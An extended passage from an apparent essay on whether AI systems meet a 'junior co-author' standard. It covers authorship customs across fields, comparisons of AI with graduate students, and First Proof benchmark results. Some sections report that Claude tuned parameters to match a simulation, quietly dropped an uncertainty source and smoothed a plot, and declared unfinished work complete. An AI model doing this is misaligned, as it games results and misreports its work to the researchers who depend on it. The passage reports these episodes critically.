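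Physics also has looser authorship rules than medicine. Marušić and colleagues report a survey of American Physical Society members in which each additional author had a 23% chance of failing the society's guidelines but a 67% chance of failing the medical editors' criteria, so whether a contributor passes can depend on which rule the tester applies.

### Biomedicine and the people left off papers

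In a biomedical laboratory, the first author has usually done most of the experiments, and the last author runs the group. A graduate student typically becomes an author by producing data, which involves growing cells, preparing samples and repeating a measurement until it is reliable. To be first author, the student usually has to carry the project through to a draft.

Technicians may do similar bench work and not be named at all. People with statistical expertise are credited more often. According to Marušić and colleagues, 65% to 88% of articles in general medical journals listed the methodologist, who advises on study design and statistics, as an author.

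Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022), in *Women are credited less in science than men*, used university payroll records to find people left off author lists. The records show who was paid from each research grant, so the researchers could compare each team's members with the names on its publications. They covered 9,778 teams in many fields, with 128,859 people, 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents. They counted how many people employed between 2013 and 2016 were named on at least one article or patent from 2014 to 2016.

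| Position | Share named at least once |
|---|---|
| Faculty | 45.7% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 25.2% |
| Graduate students | 18.7% |
| Research staff | 8.6% |
| Undergraduates | 2.6% |

Fewer than one in five graduate students working on a grant became an author or inventor in a three-year period. Some of the others had just started, some had papers that came out later, and some had not done enough, so the low share does not mean that students were cheated of credit. The records list who was paid and for how many days, but not what each person contributed.

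Among graduate students, 21.4% of the men and 15.0% of the women were named as an author at least once. After Ross and colleagues controlled for team, job title and days worked, women of all ranks were still about 13% less likely than men to be named on a given article from their team. In a separate survey of 2,660 scientists, 43% of women and 38% of men said they had been left off a paper they had contributed to. Both sexes most often said this was because others had underestimated their work.

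Whether a human would have become an author for the same work depends on which human the tester imagines. The tester can avoid this problem, as with guest and ghost authorship, by judging the work against a written rule.

### Economics, psychology and the humanities

Economists commonly list authors alphabetically, as mathematicians do. Many employ research assistants, who may be doctoral students, to clean the data, write the code and run the regressions. Economists usually thank these assistants in a footnote. To become an author, an assistant normally has to help choose the question, build the model or work out how to use the data to distinguish causation from correlation.

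The line between authorship and acknowledgement can shift with a journal's prestige. Marušić and colleagues cite a study that found articles in more prestigious economics journals had more authors, and fewer people in the acknowledgements, than articles in less prestigious ones. They treat this as a sign that prestige affects decisions about authorship, though the better papers may have needed more authors.

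In surveys going back to 1970, psychologists generally said that a student should be first author of work from their own master's or doctoral thesis, even if the adviser had contributed significantly to the research and the writing. In mathematics, the adviser would often not be listed as an author of such work. Psychologists also generally agreed that collaborators who contribute substantially to most aspects of the research and writing deserve authorship even if they are paid.

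Marušić and colleagues describe a survey of education researchers in which students gave significantly more credit than others did to the tasks that usually fall to students, including entering and analysing data, reviewing the literature and writing the methods section. A panel of students would therefore be more likely than a panel of professors to credit an AI for doing those tasks.

In the humanities, most authors publish alone. Times Higher Education groups history and literature with mathematics as fields where one person can publish a worthwhile contribution under their own name, provided they thank the people who supported them. A history student who searches an archive for a professor can expect thanks, but would have to help build and write the argument to become a co-author. Students usually become authors by writing their own articles. Marušić and colleagues found no studies of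 authorship in the humanities. In the survey by Patience and colleagues, respondents from philosophy and literature were the least willing to grant authorship for anything except writing and analysis, but there were only 52 of them.

### The same work in eight fields

Two cases show how much these customs matter. In the first, an AI writes and runs all the analysis code for a study, makes the figures and drafts the methods section, while somebody else chooses the question and interprets the results. In the second, the AI supplies only a lemma, a smaller result proved on the way to a theorem, but the authors could not prove their main theorem without it.

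The table shows the credit a student would normally receive for the same work. The entries are judgements based on each field's customs, and a particular adviser might well decide differently.

| Field | Code, figures and methods section | One decisive lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Thanks, unless the proof depends on the computation | Authorship |
| Theoretical computer science | Thanks, unless the experiments are a main result | Authorship |
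| Machine learning | Authorship, possibly in first place | Authorship in a theory paper, probably a middle place in an experimental one |
| Experimental particle physics | Authorship, but only for someone who has qualified through the collaboration | Thanks or a citation, unless the student has already qualified |
| Biomedicine | Authorship | Rarely arises; authorship if the study's statistical method depends on it |
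| Economics | Thanks | Disputed; authorship is likelier in a theory paper |
| Psychology | Probably authorship, though opinions differ | Rarely arises outside mathematical psychology |
| Humanities | Thanks | No close counterpart; thanks for suggesting a decisive argument |

The student in the first case would qualify as an author in biomedicine but not in economics. The medical editors' criteria count data analysis as a contribution, and the student has already drafted part of the paper. In economics, these tasks are close to a research assistant's job description, and economists give much more of the credit to whoever thought of the question and how to answer it.

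The psychology entry is less certain. In the 1970 survey, 55% of psychologists thought that choosing the statistical method and analysing the data was enough for authorship. This student wrote code for a method that somebody else chose, which is a smaller contribution, but also made the figures and drafted the methods section.

In mathematics, whether a lemma counts as a "decisive" contribution can depend on how original it is, as well as on whether the main theorem needs it. An author who gets stuck on a technical step can post it on a question-and-answer website and have a stranger's proof by the evening. If any competent specialist could have supplied that proof, the author will probably just thank the stranger. Someone whose proof brings in an unexpected idea has a much better claim to authorship. Two specialists may disagree about which kind of proof they are looking at, particularly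 since a good trick often looks obvious once someone has explained it.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether collaborators who didn't find the lemma should be authors. In *Compiling ethical standards for coauthorship across academic fields and regions*, a discussion on a website for academics, one mathematician considers two researchers who work together until they are close to a result, when one of them has the crucial insight. He finds it hard to say that the other contributed nothing significant. Another participant, Michael Zieve, thinks a collaborator deserves authorship even if none of their work matters to the final paper, because the two had an implied contract. This rule wouldn't help an AI meet the co-author standard, which counts only what the work itself would have earned.

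### Work that a text-based system cannot do

Identical work could therefore pass the test in one field and fail it in another. The fields also differ in how much of the research an AI could attempt. A mathematics paper consists almost entirely of reasoning and writing, so a system that only reads and produces text can in principle do all of it. In biology or archaeology, such a system can plan the work and analyse the results, but it needs people or robots to handle the cells or dig. King's robot Adam could carry out its own experiments only because its laboratory equipment was part of the system.

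A text-based system can still meet the co-author standard in a laboratory science, just as statisticians become authors of medical papers without treating patients. But many biology students earn authorship through lab work, so an AI that earns it through data analysis has matched the statistician, which doesn't show whether it could replace the student.

In the survey by Patience and colleagues, physical work with samples and equipment scored lower on average as grounds for authorship than interpreting data or writing. Authorship standards therefore somewhat favor the parts of laboratory science that AI can do from a computer. An AI system could earn authorship on many biology papers without doing the laboratory tasks that take up most of a student's week.

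### Would a common scale help?

Evaluators could record the AI's roles instead of asking whether it qualifies as an author. CRediT's 14 roles are the obvious candidate because they mean the same thing whether a journal lists authors alphabetically or by contribution. An economist and a biologist could agree that the AI did the formal analysis and wrote the software, even if only the biologist would make it an author.

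How much contribution is enough for authorship depends on the criteria applied, even when the recorded roles are the same. In *Prevalence of Honorary Authorship According to Different Authorship Recommendations*, Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and colleagues examined 629,046 CRediT statements, one for each author, from 82,683 articles in the journals of the Public Library of Science (PLOS). They compared the medical editors' criteria with a version adapted for all sciences, which mainly differs in not requiring authors to draft or revise the paper. Based on their stated roles, 34.8% of authors did not meet the medical criteria, while only 3.6% did not meet the science-wide version.

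People also describe their roles inconsistently. Marušić and colleagues report that when researchers had authors fill in contribution forms twice, the answers were too unreliable to support conclusions about authorship. The answers also depended on the form's design. In one comparison of medical journals, 21.5% of authors failed the authorship criteria when they picked contributions from a list, 9.5% failed when they described their work freely, and 0.5% failed when the form stated which contributions were required. Most authors in the last group had presumably learned what to write. Logs of an AI's work would avoid some of these problems, but a person would still have to decide which role each action belonged to.

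The categories used to describe contributions have also changed over time. PLOS journals used a different classification before CRediT, and Li, Zhang and Larivière (2023) had to map one system to the other to compare papers. A tester who wanted to track AI contributions over several years would need to keep the categories fixed or build a similar mapping.

CRediT also fits some disciplines badly. It has no role for proving a theorem. The closest is probably formal analysis, which would cover both a decisive lemma and a routine regression. The investigation role covers both running a simulation overnight and spending three months at a field site. Neither role records how difficult or important the work was, which is what mathematicians care about most when deciding whether a lemma deserves authorship.

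Researchers seem to rely on contribution statements for some judgments and author order for others. The Hospitalist's *Authors' contributions to studies often unclear* (2017) describes a survey of more than 6,000 corresponding authors, who found the statements helpful for learning what skills each person had brought to a study. They still used the order of names to judge who did how much and who deserved most of the credit.

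Patience and colleagues discuss a points system that could add the missing weights. The senior researcher assigns points to each activity and divides them among the people who took part, and anyone above a threshold becomes an author. A tester could score an AI the same way. This would state each field's custom more precisely, but the weights would still have to differ between fields. If analysis earned enough points for authorship in economics, every research assistant would become an author. If it earned as few points in biomedicine as it does in economics, many statisticians would no longer qualify as authors.

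A list of roles is still worth publishing, because readers can apply their own field's rule to it. But anyone who reports a pass needs to name the field and the rule, and should choose both before the AI starts work. Otherwise a developer could find that the AI's work would earn only an acknowledgement in economics, then announce that it had met the standard for authorship in biomedicine. Researchers from different fields face a similar problem when they write a paper together. The University of Ljubljana's *Guidelines on ethical conduct in scientific publishing* quotes advice from the League of European Research Universities that they should agree on which norms to follow.

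## Comparing AI with a graduate student

After choosing a field and an authorship rule, a tester has to choose a person to compare the AI with. Most researchers choose a graduate student, but they often make the comparison loosely. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used GPT-5 to help with a proof and had to point out its mistakes over several rounds. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying this was "much like interacting with a grad student or colleague". Aaronson was describing the back-and-forth, and "grad student or colleague" covers everyone from a beginner to a professor.

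In two later experiments, Schwartz rated Claude at the level of a second-year doctoral student in physics, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers rated a result from ChatGPT at the level of a chapter in a doctoral thesis.

### A second-year physics project

In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes guiding Claude through the C-parameter paper in the last two weeks of December 2025. He based the difficulty on how his own department trains graduate students. First-year theoretical physics students at Harvard typically just take courses. Second-year students start research on a well-defined problem that is sure to work out, so the adviser can quickly spot mistakes. From the third year, students work on open-ended problems. They have to choose a direction and decide which approximations matter, and they sometimes find that the question itself was wrong.

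Schwartz thought that models could already do the coursework, so he chose a second-year problem. It was a typical follow-up, extending a method that he and two colleagues had already applied to thrust and heavy jet mass, two other numbers that describe collision debris.

Schwartz first gave all the leading models a single prompt that asked for the whole paper, including the derivation, the numerical checks and the final plot. They all failed badly, so the rest of the experiment tested whether Claude could succeed with steering. Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations he had obtained from OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, also using only text prompts.

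Each of the three models drafted a plan, and Schwartz had them merge the best parts. Claude then split the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. It worked through them in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run programs and handle files. It saved a summary after each task so that it could look up the results later. By the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. A few days later the draft looked professional, and Schwartz read it carefully for the first time.

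Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the theory match the simulation, instead of finding out why they disagreed. Schwartz had it fix the mistakes he found, and after a couple more days it reported no others. It then produced an excellent-looking plot with an uncertainty band, the shading that indicates how far off a prediction might be. The band was supposed to combine three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer.

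Some errors came from treating the C-parameter like a more familiar quantity. The draft asserted, without deriving it, that low-energy radiation raises the C-parameter linearly, which is how thrust behaves. When Schwartz made Claude start over, the relationship turned out to be quadratic. The finished paper uses this quadratic relationship to explain why the simplest version of the prediction drops abruptly at 3/4.

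The wrong central formula was the same kind of mistake. It looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error until a later reading, and confirming it took him hours. Claude also could not identify which checks to run, so Schwartz took it through the standard ones for his field, and each exposed more bugs. Claude needed about five minutes for such a check, which might take two weeks for a student who had to learn how to do it.

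GPT and Gemini also checked the calculations. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but Schwartz still found a few places where they had all missed the same terms. The corrected plot looks much like the doctored one, so a reader could not have told which was right by looking at them.

### The ladder of student years

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months alone. Pattison, in *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, reports similar figures from a Harvard panel in April 2026. Schwartz says that Claude sped up his research tenfold. The project took two weeks with Claude, which is about 6 to 11 times faster than his estimate for working alone, so the tenfold claim is near the high end of that range. Compared with his estimate for working with a student, two weeks is 26 to 52 times faster.

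These estimates are guesses by an experienced adviser, since no student tried the same problem. They also imply that Schwartz works several times faster without a student than with one. The student would spend much of that year or two learning the subject.

Schwartz concluded from this one project that models had reached the level of a second-year graduate student by December 2025. He dates first-year level to about August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for basically any Harvard course. He expects models to reach the level of a finished doctorate or a postdoc by about March 2027, based on "blunt extrapolation". A postdoc is a researcher with a doctorate and a temporary post, who usually works more independently than a student. Schwartz doesn't show the calculation, but advancing one year of graduate school every four months would put models at fifth-year level in December 2026 and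 one level beyond that in April 2027.

That line runs through only two points, coursework and a calculation done under close supervision, and they measure different abilities. The third stage would require choosing a research direction, which is where Schwartz thinks models are weakest. He says they lack "taste", a sense of which ideas will lead somewhere before anyone has worked them out. The time models took to get from coursework to supervised calculation is a poor guide to how long they will take to acquire taste.

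Schwartz was bolder at a meeting of the American Physical Society that March, where he predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*). He measured intelligence by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which he said was growing about tenfold a year. This measure is crude because a smaller model can outperform a bigger one. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, objected that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that so far only humans do it. But he also said that AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade, so the two men disagreed less about the long run than their talks suggested.

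Models have since become much better at calculation. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of problems collected by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru. Physicists contributed results they had worked out but never published, so no model could have read the answers. Each problem takes a top physicist about a day. In September 2026 Raju reported that leading models solved about 60% of the problems, and by the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%.

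The same month, von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, described how a challenge he had set AI companies was met within about a month. Von Hippel, a science writer who used to work in theoretical physics, had asked for a calculation in a simplified theory of particles to nine loops, where each loop adds a correction that is much harder to calculate. Physicists knew in principle how to do it, so the challenge tested the ability to carry out an enormous computation and required no new theory. No adviser would give that calculation to a second-year student. But the model did not have to choose the problem in either trial, so both are weak evidence about the upper rungs of Schwartz's ladder.

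### Gowers and the sumset problem

Gowers, a Fields Medallist, gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open questions from a paper by the mathematician Mel Nathanson. In combinatorics, Gowers's field, papers often raise more questions than their authors have time to try. Some of these turn out to be fairly easy, and supervisors like to give them to beginners. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) reports that the model produced "PhD-level research in an hour or so" with no serious mathematical input from Gowers.

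The questions concern sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers consists of the distinct totals made by adding any two numbers from the set, or any number to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has five totals, from 0 to 4, while {0, 1, 3} has six. A set of *k* numbers has at least 2*k* − 1 totals and at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2, and every size in between is possible.

Nathanson had shown that sets of *k* integers below 2<sup>*k*</sup> are enough to achieve every possible sumset size, and asked whether smaller integers would do. ChatGPT took 17 minutes to find a construction whose largest integer grows only like *k*². For *k* = 20, 2<sup>*k*</sup> is over a million and *k*² is 400, although the actual limit is some multiple of *k*². Quadratic growth is the best possible, because the largest sumsets have about *k*²/2 members and need a range containing at least that many integers.

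ChatGPT's trick was modest. Both constructions combine evenly spaced numbers, whose sums overlap a lot, with a set whose sums are all different. Nathanson had in effect used powers of 2 for the second set, and ChatGPT replaced them with a much more compact set that specialists already knew. Gowers thinks this swap becomes obvious only after someone has redescribed Nathanson's argument. He couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had found it that way.

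He then tried the harder version, which involves adding *h* numbers at a time instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had shown how to achieve all the possible sizes when *k* is large, but his sets contained numbers that grew exponentially with *k*. A polynomial bound on these numbers would grow like a fixed power of *k*, so for large *k* it would be far smaller than an exponential one. ChatGPT's first attempt took 17 minutes and improved Rajagopal's bound without making it polynomial. Rajagopal called this first step a routine modification of his own work.

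Gowers then asked for a polynomial bound. After about 14 minutes ChatGPT had an outline with some unchecked technical statements. It checked them in another 9 minutes and took 32 minutes to write up the result as a paper. All its work on the harder version, including both write-ups, took just under two hours.

Rajagopal's proof needed sets of numbers with a small, predictable number of coincidences among their sums. He used geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, which have such coincidences because four copies of one term add up to the next. But the terms quadruple at every step and soon become huge. ChatGPT instead used separate pairs, each made of a number and four times that number, and picked the starting numbers so that hardly any other coincidences occur. This gives about half as many coincidences as the geometric series, which is enough for the proof, and no number is multiplied by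 four more than once.

Rajagopal found the idea original and clever, and wrote that he would have been very proud to come up with it after a week or two of thought. He judged the proof almost certainly correct and noted that most of it closely follows his own. The bound is very loose. When adding three numbers at a time, Rajagopal's working gives a limit of about *k*<sup>270</sup>, but the true answer might be as low as *k*³.

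Gowers called the result "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He thought it leant too heavily on Rajagopal's ideas to be amazing, but he also thought a student would have needed quite some time to digest Rajagopal's paper and find the extension. He said the result would definitely have been publishable if a person had produced it. He saw no point in submitting it to a journal, so no journal has tested that judgment.

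Gowers says that his own mathematical input was zero. However, Rajagopal had asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether there were sets that behave like his geometric series but contain only numbers of polynomial size. Rajagopal had no idea whether such sets existed or how to begin building them, but an adviser who tells a student exactly what kind of object to look for has supplied a useful part of the solution.

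The two ratings are hard to compare because Schwartz rated Claude as a worker, including all the help it needed, while Gowers rated a result that ChatGPT produced. A thesis contains several chapters, and its author usually has to decide what at least some of them should be about, so a chapter-sized result doesn't put ChatGPT on the level of someone who has earned a doctorate.

### Which student?

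Rajagopal's career suggests that a student's year is an imprecise measure of research ability. He was at a summer research programme for undergraduates when he built the framework that ChatGPT later extended with a doctoral-level result. Gowers says that some of his doctoral students hardly needed training, while most beginners are hard to teach to do research. Schwartz was looking for prompts like the instructions he would give a "talented" second-year student, which is a higher standard than an average second-year student.

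Students also learn during a project. A student who had spent a year on the C-parameter would know the standard checks by the end and would run them unprompted the next time. Schwartz notes that the grunt work he happily handed to Claude is one of the main ways students learn. Claude improved during the project mostly through changes to its files. Schwartz added standing instructions, such as a ban on phrases like "this becomes" when they covered a skipped step, but these helped only a little. The comparison is therefore between a model and a student at one moment.

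In some ways Claude was much better than any student. It went through more than 110 drafts and hundreds of test plots without tiring. Its speed also lets an adviser tolerate more errors. A student who made a mistake in every section and took two weeks to fix each one would never finish, but an assistant that fixes a mistake in five minutes may be worth having, even though the adviser works no faster than before.

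Other errors don't clearly match any stage of graduate training. Schwartz admits that he would also have had to check everything in a new student's first project, but says that no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. A student who knowingly deleted an uncertainty because it looked too big could face a misconduct investigation. The second-year rating covers Claude's ability to calculate but not this behaviour, which would matter more than the calculations if a person did it.

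The comparison also depends on the judge. Schwartz chose the problem, steered the work and graded it, knowing all along that he was grading an AI. He published the account as a guest on Anthropic's website. Knowing that the work is a machine's could bias a rating either way. A supervisor may be amazed that a program can do the work at all, or may dismiss an idea as recombination that they would praise in a student. Gowers had an independent specialist, Rajagopal, assess the proof, but Rajagopal also knew where it came from, and it built on his own paper.

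### A postdoc on some days

Cohen's *Claude the scientist(?)* describes a less clear-cut case from neuroscience, a study of typing mistakes based on 236 million keystrokes from 168,000 people. Cohen, who used to run a research laboratory, treated Claude as a postdoc. Claude wrote the analysis code and most of the paper. Cohen ran the code, reported the results to Claude and made the main decisions about direction.

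Throughout the project he tried to place Claude at one of three levels he knew from his laboratory: research assistant or master's student, doctoral student, and postdoc. Sometimes Claude's thinking was as good as he would expect from a postdoc. At other times it enthusiastically pursued an idea that was not going to work and probably wasn't interesting, which he associated with someone very junior. He concluded that trying to rank Claude had been a mistake, because working with AI is a different kind of experience.

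In one episode, Claude reported that people held keys down for about 85 milliseconds less before a typing error. Cohen looked at the full distribution and saw that something was wrong. The median had barely changed, and a minority of events caused by keyboard mechanics had lowered the average. Claude twice offered confident explanations that turned out to be false, but once Cohen had pointed to the real problem, Claude quickly wrote the analyses that described it.

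Cohen thinks critics hold AI to a standard they would never apply to people, since he would not want most doctoral students or postdocs to publish without supervision either. He invited Claude to add a note to his post, and Claude used it to dispute this point. It wrote that junior researchers who are unsure often let it show, whereas it makes its mistakes in fluent prose and well-formatted code. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but this one agrees with what Cohen and Schwartz both encountered. An adviser learns to notice when a student sounds hesitant and to check that part first, but has to check everything Claude produces.

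### Counting in human time

Evaluators can avoid academic ranks by asking how long the same work would take a person. The experiments above give four answers.

| Work | Time for a person | Source of the estimate | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-parameter paper | 3–5 months for an expert alone, 1–2 years with a student | Schwartz | Finished in two weeks under close supervision |
| Idea behind the polynomial sumset bound | A week or two | Rajagopal | Found and wrote up a proof in under an hour |
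| Unpublished physics problems | About a day each for a leading physicist | Kagan-Kans | GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% |
| Study of typing errors | Possibly no longer than with AI | Cohen | Finished, with many rounds of checking |

Cohen was not sure that using Claude had saved him any time. Each exchange was fast, but there were many of them and he had a lot to check. He points out that supervising students usually slows research down too. Schwartz reports saving a lot of time on a project with similar problems. One difference is that Schwartz had a definite target and knew what a correct answer should look like, while Cohen was exploring a large dataset without specific hypotheses.

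Units of time mean the same in every department, but a comparison still has to specify who would do the work. Schwartz estimates that the C-parameter paper would take a few months or a couple of years, depending on the person. The time a task takes also differs from its difficulty. A person may need a week to have one good idea and another week to produce many simple plots, so an AI that saves both weeks has done two very different things.

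Most of these figures also depend on someone imagining what a person would have done. Peter Kirgis and colleagues have introduced a method called shadow evaluation that comes closer to a real comparison. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the method as giving AI agents the central question of a study that human researchers have completed but not yet published. In the group's two case studies, both in machine learning, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers then assessed whether the agents' work was good enough to publish. These researchers know the problem well, but they may prefer their own approach. An adviser could extend the method to students by giving a student and an AI the same question.

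### A profile instead of a rung

Cohen's conclusion resembles an objection that José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five co-authors made in *The next Turing tests*, published in *Science* in August 2026. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary of the article from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), reports that they reject the picture of AI progress as one ladder that leads up to human level and beyond. They would instead ask whether a system's profile, meaning its mixture of abilities, behaviours, strengths and weaknesses, suits a particular role.

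Academic ranks are useful for people because human abilities tend to develop in a certain order. If a student can derive a new formula in quantum field theory, the adviser can safely assume that they can also count the items on a list. Claude derived the formula, with help, but had earlier declared a stage of 14 tasks complete after doing 7. An AI's success at one second-year task is therefore much weaker evidence of how it will do on the next than a student's success would be.

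Hernández-Orallo also co-led the development of a practical alternative that uses 18 cognitive dimensions in place of a single score, as described in AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The method compares how much of each ability a task demands with how much of it a model has shown. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* emphasises the prediction of results on new tasks, which a label such as "second-year student" does not provide. But a research project lasts for weeks and its demands change over that time. An adviser would still need to know how often the model will hide a problem, and a profile built from short questions may not reveal that.

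The *Science* article also goes beyond the co-author standard by considering whether working with an AI makes people more capable or leaves them dependent on it, and whether its use benefits society overall. Schwartz says that he now learns constantly and never gets stuck. Cohen worries that a doctoral student who relied on Claude as much as he did would learn very little. An AI could earn co-authorship whether or not the person working with it learned much.

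The co-author standard can survive the objection about uneven ability profiles if testers stop matching systems to a stage of training and ask only whether they can fill the role of junior co-author on a particular kind of paper. People with uneven abilities already fill such roles. Statisticians co-author medical papers, for example, and nobody asks what year of medical school their work corresponds to. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a related argument from a comment in *Nature* that people infer each other's abilities from behaviour and accumulated evidence, without examining how anyone's mind works, and should not demand more of machines. By that reasoning, testers should judge a system's work on many papers and record what help it needed on each.

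This reply saves the standard but does little to support Schwartz's ladder, which assumes that AI will acquire abilities in roughly the order that students do. His later work is evidence against that assumption. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he "stopped fighting Claude" and looked for problems that suited it. The result was BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, and Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields, a wider range than any student has. But at first the connections were often correct but of little scientific interest, and Schwartz had to bring in experts to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

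His forecast for March 2027 may therefore be impossible to score, because it depends on which of a postdoc's skills is being tested. The nine-loop result suggests that models reached postdoc level early at carrying out very hard calculations, but as of October 2026 Claude still needed the experts to know which calculation was worth doing.

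## Blind refereeing of AI proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, is the closest anyone has come to a formal version of the co-author standard. It divides up the jobs that Schwartz did alone in the C-parameter trial and removes his steering of the AI. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. The organisers run AI systems on the problems without human help, and experts referee the proofs without knowing which system wrote them.

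### A first batch without grades

For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems, gave anyone a week to work on them and then released the solutions. The rules barred mathematical help from humans, but nobody enforced them. Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. The blog siliconreckoner, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it ran its model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. Those suggestions were steering, because a large part of an adviser's job is telling students which abandoned ideas to revisit.

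Nobody formally graded the submissions either. Participants discussed them in an online forum, and according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. The batch produced some correct proofs, but nobody could say how many a given system would have found alone. The organisers treated the batch as a trial run. They set up a non-profit foundation and redesigned the test so that they would run every system themselves.

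### From problem to verdict

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the new procedure in *First Proof Second Batch*. They asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages that had never been made public. Each contributor wrote out the proof, and another expert checked it. Before any AI system ran, contributors also registered a statement about how new the argument was and how hard the problem had been. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September and not to discuss the problems with any AI outside an approved test.

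That test took place in late April. Contributors gave their problems to several models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to 30 minutes, through a service that did not keep the data. The organisers wanted to remove any problem that a standard method or a closely related published proof would settle. They dropped two, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. No model solved any of the remaining ten. This filtering makes the benchmark harder than an ordinary sample of the small results mathematicians need, but only a little, since it removed just two problems.

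Only systems built on publicly available models could enter. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese report on the results, notes that this rule excluded Aletheia, a Google system designed for mathematics. The organisers installed each system on a rented cloud computer, gave it all ten problems in one file and collected what it produced within 24 hours. Nobody could prompt it again or choose the best of several answers. The organisers call the autonomy of these runs "near-guaranteed".

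Thirty referees then met at Harvard for two days in June. Each solution carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and went to two or three referees, who gave most weight to correctness. They chose between four grades:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors that an author could readily correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant effort to repair.
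- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades count as a pass, so the boundary between minor and major revisions matters most. When some referees asked where it lay, the organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the area had fixed the error. If the referee would be confident enough to accept the correction without reviewing it, the revision was minor. This is a good rule because it replaces a vague question about the size of a gap with one about what the referee would do. An editorial board read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

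The referees knew that an AI had written each proof, but not which system. The organisers included no human solutions, so nobody knows how the same referees would have judged a student's proof.

Tao has complained that most evidence about AI in mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists his four reasons: developers announce successes and not failures, they often don't disclose the costs, the extent of human guidance is unclear, and the answer may already be in the literature. First Proof addresses the first three well by publishing every result on a fixed set of problems, along with the costs and the logs. The fourth is harder to address, because a similar problem can be in the literature even if the test problem is unpublished.

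### Seventeen passes out of 39

Four systems took part in the second batch. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team mostly at ETH Zurich, used the same model but had other models criticise and improve its answers. A team at UCLA that included Tao entered another harness built on GPT-5.5 Pro, and a Princeton team entered Momus, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives counts of the editorial verdicts.

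| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors on OpenAI's servers stopped it from answering Problem 6. ChatGPT solved that problem, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil plausibly would have too. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Technical trouble also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model.

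Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil was better value than the UCLA harness, because it passed two problems that ChatGPT failed.

Problem 5, one of these two, concerns a quantity that changes at random over time and gets a push whenever it is exactly zero. The contributors asked whether such a system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. Standard methods fail because the push is so abrupt. A group of three had needed four to five weeks to prove that there is at most one. They said the proof had required combining some members' knowledge of equilibria with others' knowledge of how to control the irregular terms. ProofCouncil found a different proof for $313. One of its intermediate results was stronger than the corresponding human one, and all three referees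 rated the solution essentially flawless.

### Students' time and machines' grades

The contributors' estimates let us compare the verdicts with the graduate student yardstick. The estimates are guesses, but the contributors made them before they knew how any system had done. The verdicts below are in the order ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT, Momus.

| Problem | Contributors' estimate | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
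| 2. Möbius bands | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knew an earlier proof; possibly years otherwise | Minor, minor, minor, reject |
| 4. Maps between four-dimensional boxes | About two weeks for a postdoc spending a third of the time on it | Four rejections |
| 5. Random evolution | Four to five weeks for a group of three | Flawless, reject, reject, reject |
| 6. Lattices | Four to five months for two mathematicians | No submission, flawless, flawless, reject |
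| 7. A topological counterexample | Three or four hours | Flawless, minor, flawless, minor |
| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced student in the area | Reject, major, reject, reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year student | Major, reject, major, reject |

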